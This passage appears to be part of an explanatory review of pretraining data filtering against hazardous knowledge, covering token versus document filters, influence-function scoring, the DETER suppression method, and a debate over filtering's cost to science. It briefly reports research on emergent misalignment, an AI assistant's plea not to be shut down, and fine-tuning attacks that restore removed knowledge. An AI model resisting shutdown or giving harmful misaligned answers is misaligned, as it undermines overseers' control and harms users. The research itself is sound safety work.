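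On general web text, the document-filtered models in this experiment had slightly lower loss than the unfiltered ones, while the token-filtered models had slightly higher loss. This is probably because document filtering makes room for other documents, whereas masked tokens provide no training signal and placeholders disrupt some of the context. So token filtering slightly raises loss even with a perfect classifier.

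When unwanted text is spread thinly, discarding whole examples can reduce a model's capabilities far more than masking individual tokens. In a fine-tuning test by Tyagi and colleagues, a model trained with loss masking solved 67% of coding tasks within five attempts, compared with 61% after ordinary training. Dropping every conversation with a masked token protected the secrets equally well, but the model solved only 28% of the tasks. The test is an extreme case, since nearly nine in ten conversations contained a planted secret. Only 293 of 11,250 conversations remained after filtering, and the model trained on them for about 77 passes instead of the usual two.

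Token filtering is less effective when a developer applies it only to the last part of the training text, perhaps to save effort. Rathi and Radford tried several starting points for loss masking in models of up to 521 million weights. They found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter roughly ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown.

### What the largest models could still answer

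At 1.8 billion weights, removal causes a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, and the unfiltered model is good enough to take exams. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly general ones, to teach it the format. They then tested it on questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), questions in the style of the US licensing exam (MedQA-USMLE), and six medical subjects from MMLU.

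On MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, all the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not. These results support the finding from the 521-million-parameter models, using tests that do not depend on the token labels. They are weaker evidence of how much medical knowledge remains, because even an unfiltered model of this size scores not far above chance on hard medical exams.

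The filters differ more clearly on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford trained another set of models as chat assistants and tested them on HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that people commonly ask search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and factually correct. The correctness test was lenient, because an answer could pass without answering the question. Even so, the researchers report that the token-filtered models gave correct answers at least 10 times less often than the unfiltered model, and up to 20 times less often in another of their summaries. Relevance and coherence fell by a factor of 3 to 4. The document filter had a smaller effect. All the models did about equally well on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, after the medical ones were removed, though each comparison rests on a single training run.

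The sample answers illustrate these ratios. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also said it comes from food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with removal described botulism as a kind of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started comparing temperatures in degrees, as if "cold" referred to the weather.

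The document-filtered model's failed answer about botulism kept the general subject but lost the details, roughly as one would expect from a model trained on many pages that mention food poisoning in passing. Losing the details might be enough for a weapons filter, since an attacker needs them. The token-filtered models were much less coherent, so part of their drop in correct answers may reflect an inability to write about medicine at all. A larger model might write more fluently about a subject filtered from its training data, which would make its errors harder to notice.

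### Labelling individual tokens

A language model can easily classify a document as medical or not. Labelling millions of individual tokens is harder, because a word like "pressure" is medical only in some contexts. Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model.

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild this list from a few items in a large stock of patterns:

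x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, fᵢ is how strongly it is present in the token, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the fᵢ at zero for any one token. The patterns, which researchers call features, then often correspond to something a person can name, such as references to health or research data about one particular drug.

The researchers used one of Google's published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the descriptions as medical or non-medical. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions did not match their behaviour well enough, which left 600 medical features.

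They then labelled tokens in two steps. First, a token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The rule requires two because some of the broader features also respond to biochemistry. Second, a token next to a medical one becomes medical too if any medical feature is active on it at all, and this step repeats until no more tokens change. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" would be labelled in the first step, and "the" and then "insert" could be labelled in the second. Without the second step, the filter would delete the technical nouns and leave the instructions around them.

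The researchers chose the numbers in this rule mostly by looking at the results, and the labels contain visible mistakes. They used the labels as noisy training data for a classifier, hoping it would learn the general pattern and ignore the errors. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute anyway.

The classifier trains on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. About three quarters of the documents are academic papers and the rest are web pages. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token to classify it well. For example, "virus" is medical if "The virus spread to several" continues with "patients", but not if it continues with "laptops". An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so Rathi and Radford trained a pair of small models, one in each direction, and joined their representations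 of each token. A linear probe then classifies the token by comparing a weighted sum of the values in the joined representation with a threshold. The table gives F1 scores for the versions they tried. The validation set mixes papers and web pages, and the test set contains only FineWeb-Edu pages.

| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million weights | 0.794 | 0.812 |
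| RoBERTa-style model trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-direction model, 61 million each way | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger two-direction model, 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final two-direction model, 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models trained for the task beat large general-purpose ones. The best evidence for this is the model in the third row, which has 122 million weights in total and clearly beats ModernBERT-large. The final model probably has 224 million weights in each direction, like the version Glarou and Jaggi built. If so, it is larger than ModernBERT-large.

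It would also make the classifier fairly compute-intensive at this scale. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Scanning the corpus would therefore use about 8% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-weight model. For a model with 200 billion weights, the share would be below 0.1%.

The researchers set each classifier in the table to flag 20% of the corpus and trained models of up to 521 million weights on the filtered data. Classifiers with higher F1 scores generally removed more medical knowledge for the same loss of knowledge in other subjects.

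### When a higher F1 makes a worse filter

This pattern does not hold between token and document classifiers. Rathi and Radford's document classifier filters less selectively than their token classifier, even though it uses the same bidirectional model and has a higher test F1 (0.941 versus 0.894).

The two scores measure success at different tasks. A 1,000-token article on diabetes might contain 500 tokens about medicine and 500 about how cells use sugar. A document classifier that flags the article is correct, so its precision for this document is 1. But the filter then deletes the 500 harmless biology tokens too, so its precision measured over tokens is only 0.5. A token classifier that wrongly flags 50 of the harmless tokens and misses 50 of the medical ones has a precision and a recall of 0.9. Its F1 is lower than the document classifier's, but it keeps 450 of the biology tokens.

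Recall has the same problem. If a page on farming contains two sentences about a human disease, a document classifier correctly labels the page non-medical, and those sentences stay in the corpus without lowering the classifier's recall. Whole documents are also easier to classify, since one confusing sentence rarely changes the subject of a page. A developer who chose between the filters by F1 would therefore wrongly pick the document filter.

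The token classifier's F1 also comes from a balanced test set, so it overstates the filter's precision on the web. An F1 of 0.894 with an accuracy of 0.89 is only possible if about half of the test tokens are medical. Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier had an F1 of only 0.78 on a random sample of FineWeb-Edu pages, where medicine appears at its natural frequency.

### How much bad labels matter

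Medicine is an easy subject to label. For a narrower or newer hazard, a developer might have few experts, ambiguous cases and no sparse autoencoder with the right features. Rathi and Radford ran several tests to see how well a filter works when its labels are poor.

In the simplest one, they took the decisions of their best classifier and flipped some at random, so that medical tokens became non-medical and the reverse. If the classifier is right with probability a and each decision flips with probability r, the error rate is

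1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

If a classifier is 89% accurate, flipping one in ten of its decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The filter's effect on medicine, measured as compute slowdown, dropped sharply with the first few added errors and then levelled off. So a developer gains most from improving a classifier that is already good. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then loses some of the abilities the developer wants to keep.

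Random flips are a convenient but unrealistic test. They let through a little of every medical topic, while a real classifier is more likely to miss one topic almost entirely, perhaps because its training examples did not cover it. Average medical loss might hardly change in that case, but the filter would still have failed if the missed topic were the one an attacker needed.

The researchers next tested whether token labels are necessary. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or single sentences, gave each token the label of the text it came from, and trained token classifiers on the result. Most of the errors in these labels are ordinary words, such as "the", that are labeled medical because they appear in a medical article. But "the" is equally common in other articles, so a classifier can learn that it is much weaker evidence of medical content than "catheter". These classifiers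 scored only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels. They were also only slightly worse as filters, although that gap grew with model size. This is encouraging for other hazards, because a language model can label sentences on almost any subject that someone can describe clearly.

In the last test, Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weaker one. They built the weak classifier on a bidirectional model with 13 million weights and trained it on up to half of the labelled data. They then used it to label the other half, and trained the 224-million-weight classifier on those labels alone. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one at classifying tokens but was consistently worse at classifying documents.

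They do not explain the difference. The number of labels may partly account for it, because random errors average out better over more examples, and half the data amounts to millions of tokens but only 64,000 documents. The finding matters most for hazards that nobody can label well, where it favours token filters. It doesn't show that a strong classifier would correct an error that its teacher makes every time.

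### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that says social media causes botulism is useless to an attacker, but it is also a poor assistant. A developer would want it to decline medical questions instead. Studies of toxic text had suggested that filtering makes it harder for a model to decline, because a model that has seen little toxic text is worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse HealthSearchQA questions in one sentence and answer Alpaca instructions normally. They counted refusals on new prompts from both sets, averaging over three runs. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The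 document-filtered model failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions.

The poor result for document filtering may depend on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary instructions and did only slightly worse than the others. Removal still had an advantage when the models were trained this way.

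Their explanation is that a model trained with removal can learn to refuse medical questions without knowing what medicine is. It has never seen medical words in training, so it can refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar ones. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because insults mostly consist of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless sentences.

If this is right, the model should be bad at distinguishing medical subjects, since all of them would be equally unfamiliar to it. The researchers tested this with linear probes on their 61-million-parameter models. Token-filtered models were about as good as unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical text. They were substantially worse than unfiltered models at separating neurology from infectious disease, and also worse than the document-filtered model. A developer could therefore train a token-filtered model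 to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions on infectious disease while answering those on neurology.

The refusal test also leaves out the hardest cases. Alpaca instructions are about everyday matters, far from medicine, and the researchers did not report how often the filtered models refused biology questions. A model that refuses anything unfamiliar might refuse some of these, particularly if the filter had removed part of their vocabulary.

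In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) study refusals close to the border and argue for keeping the hazardous knowledge in the model. They further pretrained a model on biology papers with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company that runs the model never gives users the marker.

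They applied this to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79% to 18%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Its average on harmless MMLU subjects fell only from 80% to 74%. Training on refusals alone lowered the WMDP score to 2% but also lowered the MMLU average to 48%. The model trained only to refuse declined 97 of 166 MMLU virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained with the marker.

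Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the marked answers in the fine-tuning data were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs, though wrong answers may also have disrupted training in other ways. They compared their method with unlearning and refusal training but not with a filtered model, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that removal helps a model refuse an entire subject. It does suggest that a model needs some knowledge of virology to answer one virology question and refuse the next. The method suits only closed models, because anyone with the weights could supply the marker.

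## Selecting text by its influence and suppressing what was removed

Most of the filters described so far use a classifier to find text about a subject, as a proxy for text that teaches a hazardous ability. Such a classifier can flag a news report on a nerve-agent attack, which teaches a model almost nothing about making chemical weapons, and miss a pesticide textbook that teaches some of the relevant chemistry without mentioning weapons. Holdout-loss scoring has the same weakness, because it measures how closely a document resembles known hazardous text.

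Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar mismatch for ordinary facts. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for one more step on a single sentence and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer to a factual prompt. Wikipedia sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52 percentage points on average. Sentences selected by estimated influence raised it by 0.90 points, although for half of the facts none of the ten selected sentences stated the fact.

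They also searched the model's whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. The model correctly completed a prompt about Alemayehu Shumye's place of death with "Addis Ababa". The passage with the highest influence score was a biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model had probably guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. A filter that removed every statement of the fact would have kept that biography.

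These figures may overstate the mismatch, because the researchers measured influence on the finished model. A sentence that states a fact the model has already learned will hardly change the model, even if the model learned that fact from similar sentences.

### Estimating influence

The direct way to find out what a model learns from a document is to retrain the model without it, but this is infeasible for millions of documents. Influence functions, an old tool from statistics, use a single trained model to estimate the result of that retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) gives the derivation.

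Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. Now add an example z with a small weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, called the Hessian. The weights therefore move by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*) per unit of ε. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss f shows how much the test loss moves:

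influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) shows how the loss on the example would change if each weight rose slightly, and ∇f(θ*) does the same for the test, which could be a set of questions on hazardous biology. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the example also helps with the test. The Hessian measures how steeply the average training loss rises when the weights move away from the minimum, so H⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions where that loss rises steeply.

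An invented model with a single weight has ∇L = −3, ∇f = −1 and H = 2, so the influence is −(−1)(1/2)(−3) = −1.5. Adding one copy of the example to a corpus of 1,000 corresponds to ε = 1/1,000, so the test loss should fall by about 0.0015. Removing a copy should raise it by the same amount. A filter for this ability would remove the examples with the most negative scores.

H is the main obstacle for a large model because it has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs would need 10¹⁶ entries in the full Hessian but only 2 × 10⁸ in the two small matrices.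 EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the curvature along each of the main directions. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, though they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

The other difficulty is that every training example needs its own gradient. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, and the resulting index of their corpus still took 87 terabytes. The simplest methods leave out H and compare only the directions of the two gradients.

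Approximate methods of estimating influence are much less accurate. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared predicted effects with real ones in 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, using fine-tuning because it is quick to repeat. The rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC, 0.18 for TrackStar (the method of Chang and colleagues) and 0.98 for MAGIC, which traces each example's effect through every step of training. MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, and nobody seems to have applied it to pretraining a large model.

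There is also a conceptual problem, because the derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum and language models stop well short of one. Grosse and colleagues therefore regard their scores as estimates of small changes around the trained weights, and expect them to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as when complex circuits form. A pretraining filter acts from the first step, before these reorganisations happen.

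The scores nevertheless suggest that the mismatch between subject and influence depends on what the model is learning. Chang and colleagues found that larger models rely more on passages that state the fact in question, so for facts the mismatch shrinks as models grow. For behaviour, it may increase with model size. Grosse and colleagues looked for the text behind an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words with the plea, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages included a scene from a novel about a lonely ship's computer, and also a story that no classifier for text about AI would flag, about a man close to death in a desert.

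### Removing text by influence

No published experiment seems to have used influence scores to remove an unwanted ability at full pretraining scale. In 2025, Chen and colleagues named this as a direction for future work. Existing experiments involve either fine-tuning or very small pretraining runs.

Quirke and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a weapons hazard. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly the hazardous biology papers from the WMDP project. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the biology questions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the top 10% of tokens. This raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped 10% at random. The scores are clearly informative, but random removal is a weak baseline, and they did not compare MAGIC with a token classifier, which would also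 do far better than chance.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares removing training examples by their influence with removing them by a classifier's rating. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

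WildGuard was at a disadvantage here because all the examples were harmful, so the researchers also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while influence scores did clearly worse (0.917). Yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. As with Rathi and Radford's document and token filters, a higher score on labels did not mean better filtering. The experiment is less encouraging for safety, since training on just 5% of the bad advice made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it.

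Influence scores should have the largest advantage over classifiers where no classifier could work. One such case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) had a model that preferred a particular animal generate lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another model on those lists. The second model often acquired the preference. Masking the tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores removed a significant part of the effect. Dropping whole lists was unreliable; it worked for some animals with Qwen2.5-3B but hardly at all for most animals with OLMo-3-7B, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

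Token scores also did better in the only one of these experiments that trained models from scratch. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make models less toxic, using a pretraining corpus of one billion tokens. Removing up to 10% of documents by ordinary influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. High-scoring documents often contained many common words unrelated to toxicity.

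Coalson and colleagues then changed three things. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, selected at most 2% of tokens, and trained the model to make those tokens less likely:

L = −Σ log p(unselected tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens),

with λ = 1. They sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For a model with a billion weights, that share fell from 59% to 6.5%. Removing documents with a toxicity classifier brought it down only to 36%, even though the same classifier judged the results. The new method also raised perplexity on ordinary web text by 19%, while the classifier filter left it almost unchanged. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from influence scores, because the classifier's documents were only removed, whereas the selected tokens also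 carried a penalty.

Computing time may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Scoring one billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Using a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours, and the smaller model's scores worked about as well for training larger models. At that rate, scoring the 550 billion tokens used for *Deep Ignorance* would take about 4,100 GPU-hours.

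But a small model can be toxic without being able to answer questions on virology. Influence scores for an expert ability probably require a model that already has some of that ability, so a developer would first have to train one on unfiltered text. Paulo and colleagues also found that scores from one model transferred only partly to others.

Some methods avoid gradients and compare the model's internal activity on a piece of text with a direction linked to the unwanted trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applied activity-based scores to OLMo 2's post-training data, and removing the flagged examples reduced one harmful behaviour by 63% while preserving all the tested capabilities. However, *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple vector filters sometimes missed the harmful examples completely when the data came from an unfamiliar domain, such as school mathematics. This is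 a concern for pretraining because a web corpus contains many unfamiliar domains.

### Training against the removed documents

A filtered model may still learn part of the forget domain from the remaining text, regardless of how the developer selects what to remove. To counter this, Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, trains the model on the filtered corpus as usual but periodically takes a step that makes it worse at predicting the removed documents. DETER changes all the model's weights, whereas gradient routing confines unwanted knowledge to removable parameters.

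Medicine is again the forget domain, and the document filter again removes 20% of tokens. Suppression uses only the highest-scoring quarter of this text, or 5% of the corpus. Of the documents above this stricter threshold, 94% are medical, and about half of all medical documents score above it. The threshold is high because the model trains against these documents, so including a harmless one does more damage than merely discarding it.

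After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one suppression step on a batch of these documents:

θ ← Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); cη), with L_F(θ) = (1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens).

L_F is the ordinary loss on the n tokens of the batch with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the medical text less probable. This is called gradient ascent because it raises the ordinary loss. The learning rate η is the step size that pretraining uses at that point, and it is multiplied by c, which is 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. "Update" is one step of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. The suppression steps add about 2% to the training compute.

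The optimizer combines each gradient with running averages of earlier ones. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for pretraining and suppression. When they used the same averages for both in a 113-million-weight model, loss on medical articles rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but loss on biology also rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. How strongly a method suppresses knowledge before anyone tampers with the model is therefore a poor guide to how long the suppression will last.

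They trained models at four sizes, from 113 million to 1,030 million weights, on about 20 tokens per weight, and compared DETER with three baselines. The first two are their document filter and their token filter, each used alone. The third applies RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP project, to the document-filtered model after training. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random pattern and is meant to leave its activity on other text unchanged. This baseline used the same amount of medical text as DETER.

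The table shows changes in loss relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, before any tampering. The medicine and biology columns use loss on the correct answers to exam-style questions, and the last column uses loss on general web text.

| Weights | RMU: medicine | RMU: biology | DETER: medicine | DETER: biology | DETER: general text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | +3.54 | +0.96 | +3.94 | +1.01 | +0.02 |
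| 224 million | +3.61 | +0.78 | +4.19 | +0.73 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | +5.10 | +1.01 | +4.79 | +0.70 | +0.04 |
| 1,030 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 |

The damage to biology shrinks as the models grow. In the largest model, DETER damages biology about a third more than the document filter alone does, and much less than the token filter does. DETER damages medicine about four times as much as biology in the smallest model and about seven times as much in the largest, although part of the improvement at the largest size may come from the lower value of c. It does little damage to general web text at any size.

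### Undoing the suppression

To test how long the effect lasts, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned every model on medical articles from PubMed, with whichever learning rate worked fastest. They counted the tokens each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed articles. The figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs, in millions of tokens.

| Weights | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filter |
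| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

At the largest size, RMU harmed performance on medicine more than DETER did, yet training on 0.15 million tokens undid RMU's suppression. DETER's advantage apparently comes from suppressing the material during pretraining. In a 521-million-parameter model, applying gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining increased the training needed for recovery by only about 5% over filtering alone.

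The amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs is still small in absolute terms. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the pretraining text, and fine-tuning on it takes roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which a modern data-centre processor can do in about a minute. The difference between 0.10 and 2.09 million tokens would matter little to an attacker with even a modest collection of medical articles. The trend matters more than these amounts if the ratio keeps growing with model size.

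A filtered model can be fine-tuned to match the unfiltered model on PubMed articles without regaining all of its medical knowledge. When the 521-million-weight DETER model reached that point, its loss on the answers to medical questions was still 2.32 higher than the unfiltered model's. The fine-tuning had probably taught it the style and vocabulary of the articles faster than their content. However, DETER's advantage over other filters is smaller on medical questions than on the articles. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, about 16 million for the largest. Both DETER models were then still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but the token-filtered models were just as bad. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet tried combining suppression with a token filter, which is an obvious next experiment.

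They also varied when suppression starts, keeping the number of suppression steps fixed and adjusting c so that loss on general text stayed similar. Starting after 60% of pretraining made the knowledge harder to restore than starting immediately, but did more damage to performance on biology. In the 521-million-weight model, recovery after the later start took 16.0 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, and biology loss rose by 1.02. With an immediate start, recovery took 13.5 times as many tokens and biology loss rose by 0.70.

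The benefit of delaying suppression seems to shrink in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so gradient ascent damages features they share. A larger model may separate them sooner. Delay is much less harmful here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments with loss masking, presumably because DETER filters documents from the beginning, even when suppression starts later.

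Medicine is a favourable test for this method because the web contains so much medical text. The suppression steps process about 2% as many tokens as pretraining, and the medical set is 5% of the corpus, so no document has to be repeated. If a weapons hazard made up one token in a thousand, the same schedule would go through the hazardous text about 20 times. The model might then learn to avoid those particular documents without losing much of the underlying knowledge.

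Skills could be even harder to suppress. Code that exploits a security flaw, for example, is mostly ordinary code, so training against it might damage general programming ability more than suppressing medicine damages knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not test a narrow hazard or a skill, and they pretrained each model only once. They also did not vary the quality of the classifier, although its errors affect both the filter and the suppression.

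## What a filter costs in wanted capability

In the published experiments, filters aimed at weapons knowledge did little visible damage to models' abilities in other subjects. But in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the explanation left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. They disagree mainly about how much useful science a model loses when a filter is strong enough to be effective.

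### The dispute over dual-use science

Wei accepted the main argument for filtering, that neither a jailbreak nor a theft of the weights can extract knowledge a model never learned. But he wrote that when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those fields fell only slightly. Broader filters gave mixed results. He thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful for science. Anthropic was not sure the lower risk would outweigh this loss. Wei also expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research with search tools. He preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, because Anthropic can update them whenever someone finds a new jailbreak.

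O'Brien, speaking for himself, agreed that a naive filter would struggle to remove dangerous science precisely. But he asked whether Anthropic had run the relevant experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether its filter was a plain keyword list or had several stages. He also asked how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, whether the tests were textbook questions or longer tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had tried to make up for the loss with additional harmless text. Wei's post contains no figures, model sizes or test names that would answer these questions.

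Published data support part of Wei's case. A filter tested by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reduced a model's above-chance score on weapons-related questions by a third, which fits his claim that narrow filters have small effects. Their results also fit his view that aggressive filters harm performance in chemistry and biology, but the threshold they chose did not significantly harm either, and they did not test whether the model could still help with research. Wei's claim that an effective filter would make a model much less useful for science, which he worded partly as a prediction, therefore rests on unpublished work and his judgement.

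O'Brien's counterexample rests on published data, but the data cannot settle the dispute. He said that his team had brought scores on hazardous biology questions close to chance without notably lowering scores on MMLU biology. The hazardous biology scores are close to chance only when the model scores each answer separately. The MMLU biology questions are at high-school and college level, and the models tested answer about 45% of MMLU correctly. Such models have little research-level biology to lose, so these tests could not detect the loss that Wei describes. O'Brien and Wei may both be right, because a filter could spare textbook biology and still remove much of what a working virologist needs. O'Brien himself suggested that a filtered model might be useful up to roughly the first year of a doctorate.

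Wei and O'Brien also set different standards for success. Wei asked whether filtering could make a model truly unhelpful for weapons work, even when it has tools, while O'Brien asked whether filtering is a worthwhile layer of protection, especially for open-weight models. O'Brien pointed out that Anthropic can weigh filtering against the usefulness of its models only because it has other safeguards.

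Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He did not rule out filtering against other threats, for example by removing papers on AI control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI system in check), or filtering subjects with few legitimate uses. The loss of useful capability he describes should be small for private data, since almost nobody needs a model that has memorised strangers' passwords, but large for cybersecurity, since network defenders need much of what attackers know.

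### How useful knowledge disappears

A filter can reduce wanted abilities by mistakenly discarding harmless text, discarding useful facts along with hazardous ones, or leaving less text to train on, and each problem has a different remedy.

The weak filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested often removes harmless documents. They printed twelve randomly chosen documents that it had removed from the last stage of training, two from each of six sources. Four contain no biology beyond, at most, a mention of Covid: a report on oil prices, an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programming question about disguising compiled code, and some French translations. Most of the rest are ordinary medicine or laboratory science, such as a review of infectious agents in Crohn's disease. The sample exaggerates the share of absurd errors because it draws equally from each source,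 while most of the removed documents came from scientific papers and web pages rather than programming forums. The researchers still think the false-positive rate is high, and they expect better classifiers to reduce it.

Removing one article about oil prices has almost no effect on a model, because thousands of similar articles remain. A filter's mistakes do more harm when they are mostly in one subject near the hazard, such as the immune response to viruses.

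Even a perfect classifier would discard useful facts that appear in hazardous documents. A paper on how a virus evades the immune system might help a vaccine designer as well as an attacker. A token filter can keep the paper's harmless paragraphs, but it must either keep or remove a sentence that is useful to both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a later post about research with AE Studio, acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

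Having less text to train on is usually the least of these problems. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of web documents. If those were of average length, 1 / (1 − 0.084) = 1.09 passes over the remaining text would restore the original amount of training. Much heavier repetition can also be harmless. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari et al., 2025) compared training sets filtered more or less strictly for quality. With suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered set could give a better model than one pass over a set ten times larger. A hazard filter that removes a few percent of a corpus should therefore reduce capability little through lost volume alone. The loss would be greater for a developer who already repeats all the good text available, or for a filter that discards half of it.

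### What replacement text can repair

O'Brien suggested replacing the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. He said that replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge in his team's models.

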